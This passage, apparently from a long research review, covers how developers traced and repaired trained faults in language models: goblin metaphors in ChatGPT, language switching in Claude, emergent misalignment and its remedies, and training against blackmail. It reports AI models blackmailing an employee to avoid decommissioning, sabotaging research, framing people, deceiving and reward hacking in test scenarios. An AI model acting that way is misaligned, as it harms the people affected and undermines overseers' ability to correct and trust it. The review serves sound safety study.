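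All this work relied on Ai2's openness. Ai2 (2026) points out that researchers could use the individual pairs, the intermediate versions of the model and the training recipes to change one part of the process and measure the effect. Outsiders can't do this for a model whose maker publishes only the final parameters. They might still find a direction for the fault and steer against it, but they couldn't trace the fault to the training data or test a repair by retraining without the pairs responsible.

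## Goblin metaphors and replies in the wrong language

Companies that keep their training data private can still trace faults to it. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of how training produced an odd habit in a commercial chatbot. OpenAI counted words and compared reward scores, while Anthropic started from the model's activations. Outsiders can't check either account against the data, and neither company tried both methods on the same fault.

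### Counting goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming.

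With GPT-5.4, mentions rose further, and OpenAI noticed that they clustered among users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". This option added a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that told the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses used the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. If the model had picked up the habit from a fashion on the internet, the mentions would probably have been spread more evenly.

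The system prompt explained some of this, but mentions had also grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the personality training. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. A reward unaffected by the words would have done so in about half of them by chance, so the tendency is clear, though OpenAI does not give the size of the difference in scores.

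That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from responses without it. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 1 in 100 responses to 1 in 10, the rate without it might rise from 1 in 10,000 to almost 1 in 1,000. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would have tested this more directly, but OpenAI reports no such run.

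Later training could then strengthen the habit. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a rewarded answer that mentions a goblin can become a training example in the next round. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

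### Repairing the reward, the data and the prompt

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. Retiring the personality removed the prompt that led to most of the mentions but did not change the model's parameters. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out training data containing creature words.

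GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet goblin mentions increased again over GPT-5.4. Correcting the data would have meant repeating at least part of the training, so OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's Codex prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the wording became public because OpenAI had posted the prompt on GitHub with the Codex code.

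An instruction like this suppresses the habit only when it is in the prompt. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblin metaphors. Prompts can also be fragile, as Karvonen and Marks found with their warnings against bias.

OpenAI does not report how often a model trained after it changed the reward and the data mentions goblins, so there is stronger evidence for its diagnosis than for its repair. Filtering the data might not have been enough on its own, as Rosser and Lee found when they tried to reduce OLMo 3's use of bold text. But OpenAI also removed the reward that had encouraged the habit, which makes its repair more likely to work.

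### How far a trained habit spreads

The goblin metaphors led to an independent experiment on open models. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to use the word "goblin" in their answers. They trained a separate copy of each model under each of 15 system prompts, then counted how often it used the word under the other prompts. The habit spread widely to other prompts when it was trained under "You are a helpful assistant", but when it was trained under some of the others, it stayed largely confined to the training prompt.

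Zhao and colleagues used activations from before training to partly predict how much a habit would spread to other prompts. For each system prompt, they averaged the activations at the last input token over 10,000 web texts, then measured how far this average pointed away from the average with no system prompt. The greater the distance, the more the habit stayed confined to the prompt it was trained under. Across goblins and three other behaviours, the correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They explain this by proposing that a model has a default persona that influences its answers under every prompt, and that training under a prompt close to the default changes this shared persona, so the new habit appears everywhere.

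To test this, they first trained a model to answer the same way under a playful prompt as with no prompt, then taught it a habit under that prompt. They measured the gap between how often the habit appeared under the playful prompt and its average rate under the others. The gap shrank from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points for sycophancy, here a tendency to confirm users' wrong answers, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblin metaphors.

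These results suggest that OpenAI's reuse of model answers could have done much to spread the goblin habit, if goblin-filled examples entered training without the Nerdy prompt. They can't show how far the reward alone would have spread it, because the goblin experiments used example answers instead of rewards. Zhao and colleagues also tested a penalty that limits changes to a model's default behaviour while it is trained to behave differently under one prompt. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, the penalty cut exploitation of a flawed reward from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested. A developer might use the penalty to keep a playful personality without changing the others.

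### Putting activations into words

Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. The model's system card, a report on its testing published in February 2026, gives an example. A distressed person wrote at 3 a.m. that they were drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

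To investigate, Anthropic's researchers used a tool that they later described in full. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call it a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, whose features people have to label, an NLA describes an activation vector in English. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study, which work as follows:

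1. The verbaliser receives an activation vector h from one layer, in a fixed prompt where a word would normally go. It writes four or five short pieces of text about the vector.
2. The reconstructor, a copy of the model cut off after that layer, reads only this text and produces a vector ĥ, its estimate of h.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to a small error ‖h − ĥ‖², and ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

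If the reconstructor can rebuild the vector from the text, the text must contain much of the vector's information. This test needs no labelled data, so nobody has to know beforehand what a vector represents. But the text can pass without being readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary passages, written by Claude Opus 4.5. They also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its initial way of writing. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers produced garbled text even though the reconstructions improved.

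They report accuracy as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average error of the NLA) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gave an average squared error of 1.0 and the NLA gave 0.3, the fraction would be 0.7. For NLAs built on three Claude models, the fraction was about 0.3–0.4 after the training on summaries and 0.6–0.8 at the end of training.

### From the explanations to the training data

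Anthropic's researchers applied the verbaliser to each word of the message about vodka. The explanation at "next", in "the next room", described the text as opening with Russian, and the one at "sitting" mentioned "broken English, likely translated from Russian". Both words come before "vodka". A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia also became active at "next". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

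They then counted mentions of languages in the explanations for five conversations where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the language of the eventual answer appeared repeatedly in the explanations long before the model wrote any of it. Other foreign languages hardly ever appeared, so the verbaliser was not mentioning languages at random.

This persistence suggested to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that the model had learned to look for the user's "real" native language. Supervised fine-tuning data would teach it to do this if someone had translated a Russian prompt into English but mistakenly left the answer in Russian. The model could then predict the answer's language only from traces of Russian in the translated prompt. Staff later found training data of this kind.

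The published accounts don't report what Anthropic did with the malformed data. They attribute the fault to early versions of the model but don't give the number of faulty pairs or the rate of language switching before or after a repair. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), states that these data caused the switching. The technical paper says only that they matched the hypothesis and corroborated it. Retraining without the faulty pairs, as Xiao and Aranguri did for OLMo 2, would test the causal claim.

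### When the explanations are false

NLAs often invent details, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. For a rhyme about a carrot, one explanation quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring words were more reliable than isolated ones. They recommend reading explanations for recurring themes and confirming any conclusion by other methods.

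These findings concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text. Claims about the model's internal reasoning are much harder to check. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successfully reconstructing a vector from an explanation proves only that the explanation identifies the vector. A cloakroom ticket likewise identifies a coat without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test of a similar system by Chalnev, in which its explanations picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

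In the vodka example, the activations might represent a Russian user, a translated text or a plan to answer in Russian. All three would produce explanations that refer often to Russian, and the champagne test doesn't distinguish between them. In another case study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an explanation by changing "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse", then steering the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. About half the time, this changed the rhyme the model was writing. They report no such test for language switching. The ambiguity did little harm in that case, because any of the three readings could have led staff to look for mismatched languages in the training data, where they could check the idea directly.

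Further training can make the explanations more accurate. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training stage in which another language model judged the claims, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially. But when they applied these rewards throughout training, the explanations became vague and heavily hedged. The method also covers only claims that the judging model can verify from the text.

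### Could a search have found the faulty pairs?

OpenAI could find its fault by counting because the fault involved a rare word and OpenAI had recorded which personality produced each response. Somebody still had to suggest the word, because users had originally complained about overfamiliarity, which no single word reveals.

Language switching is also easy to count. Language-recognition software could check every training pair and flag English prompts with answers in another language. Many flagged pairs would be harmless, such as requests for a translation. Suppose a dataset contains 20,000 such requests and 500 malformed pairs. The check would flag all 20,500, and only about one in 40 would be faulty. If the engineers then set aside every prompt that names a foreign language, they would remove most of the harmless pairs, and reading a few dozen of the rest would probably reveal the mistake.

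A search of the data could therefore very likely have found the second fault too, and the symptom suggests what to search for. The explanations gave Anthropic's staff a reason to suspect the fine-tuning data and a precise guess about the mistake. The champagne test, which helped rule out the obvious trigger, needed no access to the model's internals.

However, a broad review of the model's behaviour might have missed the fault. During training, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise several hundred thousand transcripts and rate how surprising or concerning each one was. Language switching isn't in the published list of findings. The review covered what the model wrote during training, but the mistake was in the examples the model learned from.

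Internal analysis would have a clearer advantage if nobody could recognise a translated prompt by reading it. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B English essays by speakers of nine native languages and asked it to name each writer's native language. It did better when it read an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations than when it read the essays, so the activations contained information that it couldn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the essays alone, so a developer with such a model could have it read the training prompts.

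A language check also takes far less compute for a single fault. The reinforcement learning stage of NLA training took a day and a half on 16 GPUs for Gemma-3-27B, an open model. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so it is impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. But engineers can reuse a trained NLA on other faults, including ones they can't yet describe well enough to search for. In auditing tests, NLAs have helped to uncover a goal planted in a model.

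It is less clear what an NLA would have added to the goblin investigation. It might have linked the creatures to a playful persona, but OpenAI had already found that link in its usage records and could read the reward scores directly. The distance that Zhao and colleagues measured might have been more useful, because a developer can calculate it before training a new personality and use it to estimate how far that personality's habits will spread.

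## Emergent misalignment: narrow training with broad effects

The goblin habit spread from one personality to the rest of ChatGPT's behaviour, but it stayed the same habit. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that a narrow fault in training data can cause quite different faults elsewhere. They fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. "Misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with human values or the developer's intentions, and it is "emergent" here because the training examples contain none of the new behaviour.

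### The experiment

The training set held 6,000 ordinary requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that was neither requested nor disclosed. After fine-tuning the model on this data, the researchers asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish did not count.

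*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the original misalignment rates as about 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's rate rose to 65% when the prompts evoked a coding task.

Betley and colleagues used two control datasets to narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure answers when the requests asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The researchers suggested that the second dataset did not cause broad misalignment because its requests gave an innocent reason for the insecure code.

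The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused more misalignment than insecure code did. When a user needed money, the model trained on bad advice about cars told them to rob a bank. Rewarding wrong answers during reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model.

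In these experiments, the "intended" task is itself bad. A repair succeeds if the model still writes insecure code, or gives wrong advice about cars, but behaves well everywhere else. This setup represents a more realistic case, in which a developer wants a model to learn something useful from data that also causes unwanted behaviour.

### A feature for a toxic persona

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues compared the model before and after it:

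1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer.
2. They ran both versions of the model on 44 test prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased.
3. They steered with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding any of these made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models better behaved.
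4. They read the texts that activated those ten features most.

The most powerful feature was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several other features were active on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

One proposed explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character during pretraining. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the training loss by making insecure code more probable, but it also strengthens that character's other habits. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models trained on bad answers.

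In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

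### Reversing the fault with good examples

Wang and colleagues also tried a much simpler repair. They took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, the misalignment rate was 0.1%, from a single ambiguous answer. (The paper reports 120 examples, although 35 × 4 is 140.) The same number of steps on correct health advice brought the rate to 0.5%. The model trained on secure code was also less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice, so examples from the subject of the original fine-tuning probably reversed more of the damage.

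This repair did not require the autoencoder or the feature. The feature's first contribution was a plausible explanation of why so few examples were enough, even when they came from another subject. If fine-tuning had mainly strengthened one existing character, a little training could weaken it again.

The toxic-persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature became more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

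However, the search started from a known fault and prompts that reliably triggered it. When Wang and colleagues ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. A person would have had to pick them out of those 100 by reading, because the steering test that confirmed their importance also relied on knowing the fault.

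### Which bad examples matter most

If a few good examples can reverse misalignment, removing a few of the worst training examples might prevent it. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenAI's sets of bad advice about cars, careers and education. They used data attribution to estimate how much each example contributed to misaligned answers, filtered the data by these estimates, and retrained OLMo 3 7B twelve times for each filter.

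Training on the full set of career advice produced a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing a random 20% of it hardly changed the rate, while removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40% and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The examples therefore differ in their effect, but even the less influential ones cause misalignment. Training on a selected 5% of the bad data produced rates from 20% to 60%, depending on the selection.

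How harmful a training example looks to a reader is an imperfect guide to its influence. In a set that was half good advice and half bad, WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for the influence scores. Yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. Influential examples were somewhat more likely to be overconfident and clearly wrong. This seems at odds with OpenAI's finding that subtly wrong answers cause slightly more misalignment than obvious errors. Paulo and colleagues say they cannot convincingly explain what makes an example influential.

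The scores also transfer poorly between models. Two training runs of the same model ranked the examples similarly, with correlations of 0.75–0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3–0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for the other subjects. A developer would therefore have to recalculate the scores for each model. Even then, deleting the top-scoring fifth of a wholly bad dataset would leave most of the fault.

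### Persona vectors: screening data and steering during training

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) starts from a description of a trait, so it doesn't need a model that already has the fault. Researchers have the model answer the same questions under an "evil" system prompt and a helpful one, and keep the questions where each prompt had the intended effect. They then subtract the average activations under the helpful prompt from those under the evil prompt to get the trait's direction, e.

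Engineers can use this direction to screen training data by measuring how far the answers in a dataset lie along e and flagging suspicious datasets before fine-tuning. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that movement along a persona vector during fine-tuning correlates strongly with how much the model later shows the trait. It also notes that training on invalid solutions to mathematics problems, which a search for offensive text would miss, made models more "evil".

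The other use is preventive steering, which adds the unwanted direction e to the activations during training. Suppose a dataset's wrong answers would be most probable if the activations lay 3 units further along e. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the parameters until the model produces that shift by itself. If engineers add the 3 units during training, fine-tuning doesn't have to change the parameters to produce the shift, and it disappears when the engineers stop adding it.

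*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) independently tested preventive steering on Qwen2.5-7B, using insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. Steering reduced broad misalignment by an average of 96.6%. The model still learned to write insecure code, but it learned much less of the other three tasks. For example, it gave bad legal advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 22.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. In a separate reinforcement learning test with a smaller model, ordinary training raised accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%, while training with the same steering strength lowered it from 66% to 38%.

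Steering in the opposite direction during training can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while subtracting a misaligned-persona direction. The misalignment rate rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three runs, and random directions of the same size caused no such rise. In the example above, the parameters would have to supply the 3 units and also replace what the engineers subtracted, so the model would exceed 3 units once the subtraction stopped.

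### When the data can't be corrected

Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, also works on directions during training. Researchers find candidate directions with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. A person then decides which represent unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, the method sets the activations' position along each of these directions to zero, instead of adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Karvonen and Marks, who are among the co-authors, used a similar edit in their work on hiring decisions.

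Later layers therefore receive the same input however far the earlier layers have moved the activations along the direction. Moving them along it no longer lowers the loss, so the model has to fit the examples in some other way, ideally by learning only the narrow task. The engineers switch the ablation off after training, whereas the hiring edit had to stay on whenever the model was in use.

The method leaves the training data unchanged. Drake and Eberstadt report that it reduced misalignment from training on insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral Small.

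The insecure-code experiment shows that concept ablation can work, but about 120 good examples are an easier repair. Concept ablation becomes valuable when nobody can supply such examples. In the earlier texts, for example, every nurse was a woman, so there were no counterexamples. People might also be unable to write correct answers if a system's work became too difficult for them to check. They might still recognise an unwanted concept among the model's directions and block it. Marks had this kind of case in mind in the dispute over DeepMind's results.

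*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that the method needs access to the model's parameters and a person to interpret features for each new model, and that researchers have tested it on only two models. Ablation also removes a concept completely. According to *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), this can discard task-relevant information that lies along the same direction. For instance, a medical model may need a concept of harm to recognise a dangerous dose.

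### Changing only the instructions

Inoculation prompting also leaves the answers in the data unchanged and needs no access to the model's internals. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added a system prompt, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to the training examples to ask for the unwanted trait. They then fine-tuned the model as usual and tested it without the prompt.

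Tan and colleagues used this to separate two harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model often answered in Spanish, but without the capitals.

They suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. The prompt has to describe the trait. For insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, while a similarly worded prompt that left them out did not. Their explanation would also explain why Betley and colleagues' teaching examples did not cause broad misalignment, since the requests in those examples already asked for insecure code.

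The same "evil" prompt reduced the misalignment caused by training models on insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned each narrow behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that the prompt reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. The method was less effective in Kaczér and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, where misalignment fell by about 42% on average.

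### Comparing the repairs

Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall results with a data intervention. They mixed 5% of ordinary, safe conversations into the bad data, choosing answers that an aligned model found probable and deliberately misaligned models found improbable. This selection uses the models' output probabilities, not their activations. In the table, "narrow task" means the insecure code or bad advice in the training set.

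| Repair | What it needs to know | What it changes | Fall in broad misalignment | Effect on the narrow task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on good examples | That the model is misaligned | Training data, after the fault appears | To 0.1% with secure code, 0.5% with health advice (GPT-4o) | Less insecure code after secure code than after health advice |
| Subtracting persona features | Which features control the fault | Activations in use | About 85% (GPT-4o) | Wang and colleagues allowed up to 10% incoherent answers |
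| Deleting the most influential 20% | Influence scores for the same model | Training data | From about 45% to 40% (OLMo 3 7B) | Weaker after training on only the least influential 20% |
| Preventive steering | A direction for the trait | Activations during training | 97% on average (Qwen2.5-7B) | Kept for code, much weaker for advice |
| Concept ablation | Which directions are unwanted | Activations during training | About tenfold (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B) and sixfold (Mistral Small) | A favourable trade-off, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* |
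| Inoculation prompting | A description of the trait | Instructions in the training data | From about 20% to 3% (GPT-4.1-mini); 42% on average (Qwen2.5-7B) | Kept in GPT-4.1; slightly weaker for legal and security advice in Qwen |
| Adding 5% selected safe examples | Which answers misaligned models find improbable | Training data | 94% on average (Qwen2.5-7B) | No clear loss |

Only the three sets of Qwen2.5-7B results come from the same experiment, and each set comes from a single training run. The other rows differ in model, training data and judge. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the misalignment rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers or the threshold changes.

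Safe examples also did no harm in the reinforcement learning test, where accuracy in mathematics reached 91%. But they left the model less coherent than preventive steering did. After training on medical advice, for instance, 10.6% of the model's answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 1.9% with steering.

### Faults that remain behind a trigger

Most of these tests use ordinary questions, so a repaired model can pass them and still have the fault in other settings. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations. It gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, as in a coding task. Another model was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. It behaved well when a user was bored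 on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Further training on good examples was more robust. After fine-tuning on 10,000 helpful conversations, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with the coding prompt, which was still about ten times the rate without that prompt. OpenAI repaired its model with far fewer examples and tested it on questions that didn't imitate code, so the 0.1% rate it measured may understate the remaining misalignment.

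Inoculation left triggers that were harder to guess. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "evil" prompt became misaligned again under innocent system prompts, such as a request for a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. The problem was smaller when the models trained on their own answers or on answers that included written reasoning. Anthropic uses inoculation in reinforcement learning, where both conditions usually hold, and has reported 75–90% reductions in misalignment.

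Dubiński and colleagues tested neither preventive steering nor concept ablation, so these methods may or may not leave similar triggers. Adding safe examples, as Kaczér and colleagues did, is a form of data mixing, so it probably has the same weakness.

A developer who doesn't know which training data were bad is unlikely to think of the right trigger, but OpenAI's toxic-persona feature might help. It gave its early warning at 5% insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture with the same share still misbehaved when asked to write their answers as Python strings. Their harmless data differed from OpenAI's, but the two results suggest that the feature was responding to a real fault that the ordinary questions had missed.

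## Deception, sycophancy and blackmail: repairs by further training

Emergent misalignment appeared in models that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on bad examples, but nobody had meant to teach Claude to blackmail people. In 2025 Anthropic published tests with fictional scenarios in which a model works as an agent, using tools such as email to pursue a goal on its own. In one test, the model reads that an employee named Kyle is about to decommission it and that Kyle is having an affair. Claude 4 models, like models from other companies, sometimes threatened to expose the affair.

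*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how changing the training data reduced this misconduct. The researchers used three tests of this kind, called honeypots because each gives the model an opportunity to misbehave, through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Most of the experiments further trained Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models. All of these models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the tests, so their pretraining data could not have included descriptions of the tests.

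### Demonstrations and reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried showing the model good conduct in situations like the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of such scenarios, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. The average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new answers with an extra instruction in the system prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and to respect society's rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still refused the unethical option, as it had in the first dataset, but now explained why at more length. In one transcript, it is tempted to alter performance records. It says this would be deception, objects to the unfair measure that created the temptation, and looks for a proper way to complain. Training on these answers lowered the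 rate to about 3%.

The most efficient dataset was the one least similar to the tests. It consists of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. For example, one user who protects a power grid from hackers asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to act more often without human approval. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to follow Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave.

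| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct, average of three tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22 |
| Scenarios like the tests, good conduct only | 30 million | 15 |
| Scenarios like the tests, with fuller reasons | 30 million | 3 |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to users, with rewritten answers | 3 million | 1 |

When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting step, the rate with the advice data was 19%, hardly better than with no additional data. The quality of the answers therefore mattered far more than the choice of dilemma.

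Training a model on scenarios that resemble a test can also hide a fault. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the honeypots, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations unlike its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on honeypot-like scenarios. In the experiments on Sonnet 4, the model trained on advice also had the best overall result on a broader assessment of misconduct.

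### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change how models predict an AI will behave, before training them to act as assistants. They trained base models on artificial web-style documents, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts that discuss the constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave well. They then gave the models a short, general fine-tuning on conversations. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

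Training on a large set of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because they cover only the blackmail test and come from models with much less safety training. The rate was still falling when the dataset reached about 350 million tokens, so this method needs far more text than training on the advice data does.

The stories describe an AI's reasons as well as its actions, and many show it coping with criticism or a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these themes matter, or whether any stories about a kind AI would work.

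Most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning against harmful behaviour had used plain conversations. When the researchers added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model did not need, but kept the users' requests the same, scores on the honeypots improved somewhat faster.

### What caused the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded this conduct. Training for other abilities might have caused it as a side effect. Or, because the safety training contained almost no examples of agents using tools, the model might have fallen back in that setting on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

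The researchers believe the gap was largely responsible. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which is consistent with safety training having shaped the Claude character more than the model's general idea of an AI. Training on stories about good AIs reduced misconduct without any change to the later fine-tuning. Conduct also kept improving as the researchers continued reinforcement learning, which suggests that the rewards did not cause the misconduct.

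This evidence fits the explanation but does not establish it, since a repair can work even if the diagnosis is wrong. The reinforcement learning run used only tasks designed to reduce harm, so it provides little evidence about the side effects of training for coding or other abilities. A more direct test would repeat Claude 4's training without the suspected parts. Kutasov and colleagues describe such comparisons as part of their usual process but report none for this fault. They also concede that they lack a full mechanistic explanation of why several of their methods work.

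The choice of tasks also limits what the run shows about durability. The documents' benefits lasted through the run, but that training rewarded good conduct. A harder test would be a long period of training on tasks that reward misconduct.

### Repairs proposed by AI agents

Kutasov and colleagues found their best datasets by trying many variants. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported handing this search to AI agents. They chose ten failures, among them deception, sycophancy, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection). For each they picked a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve. The search works as follows:

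1. Four agents read the research literature and write a shared survey of known methods.
2. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each propose a method and describe it in a short paper before they see any results.
3. A monitoring model reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy answers from a larger model.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where all five agents can see it. Each agent then starts again, for up to 48 hours.

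The score combines three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program calculates the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

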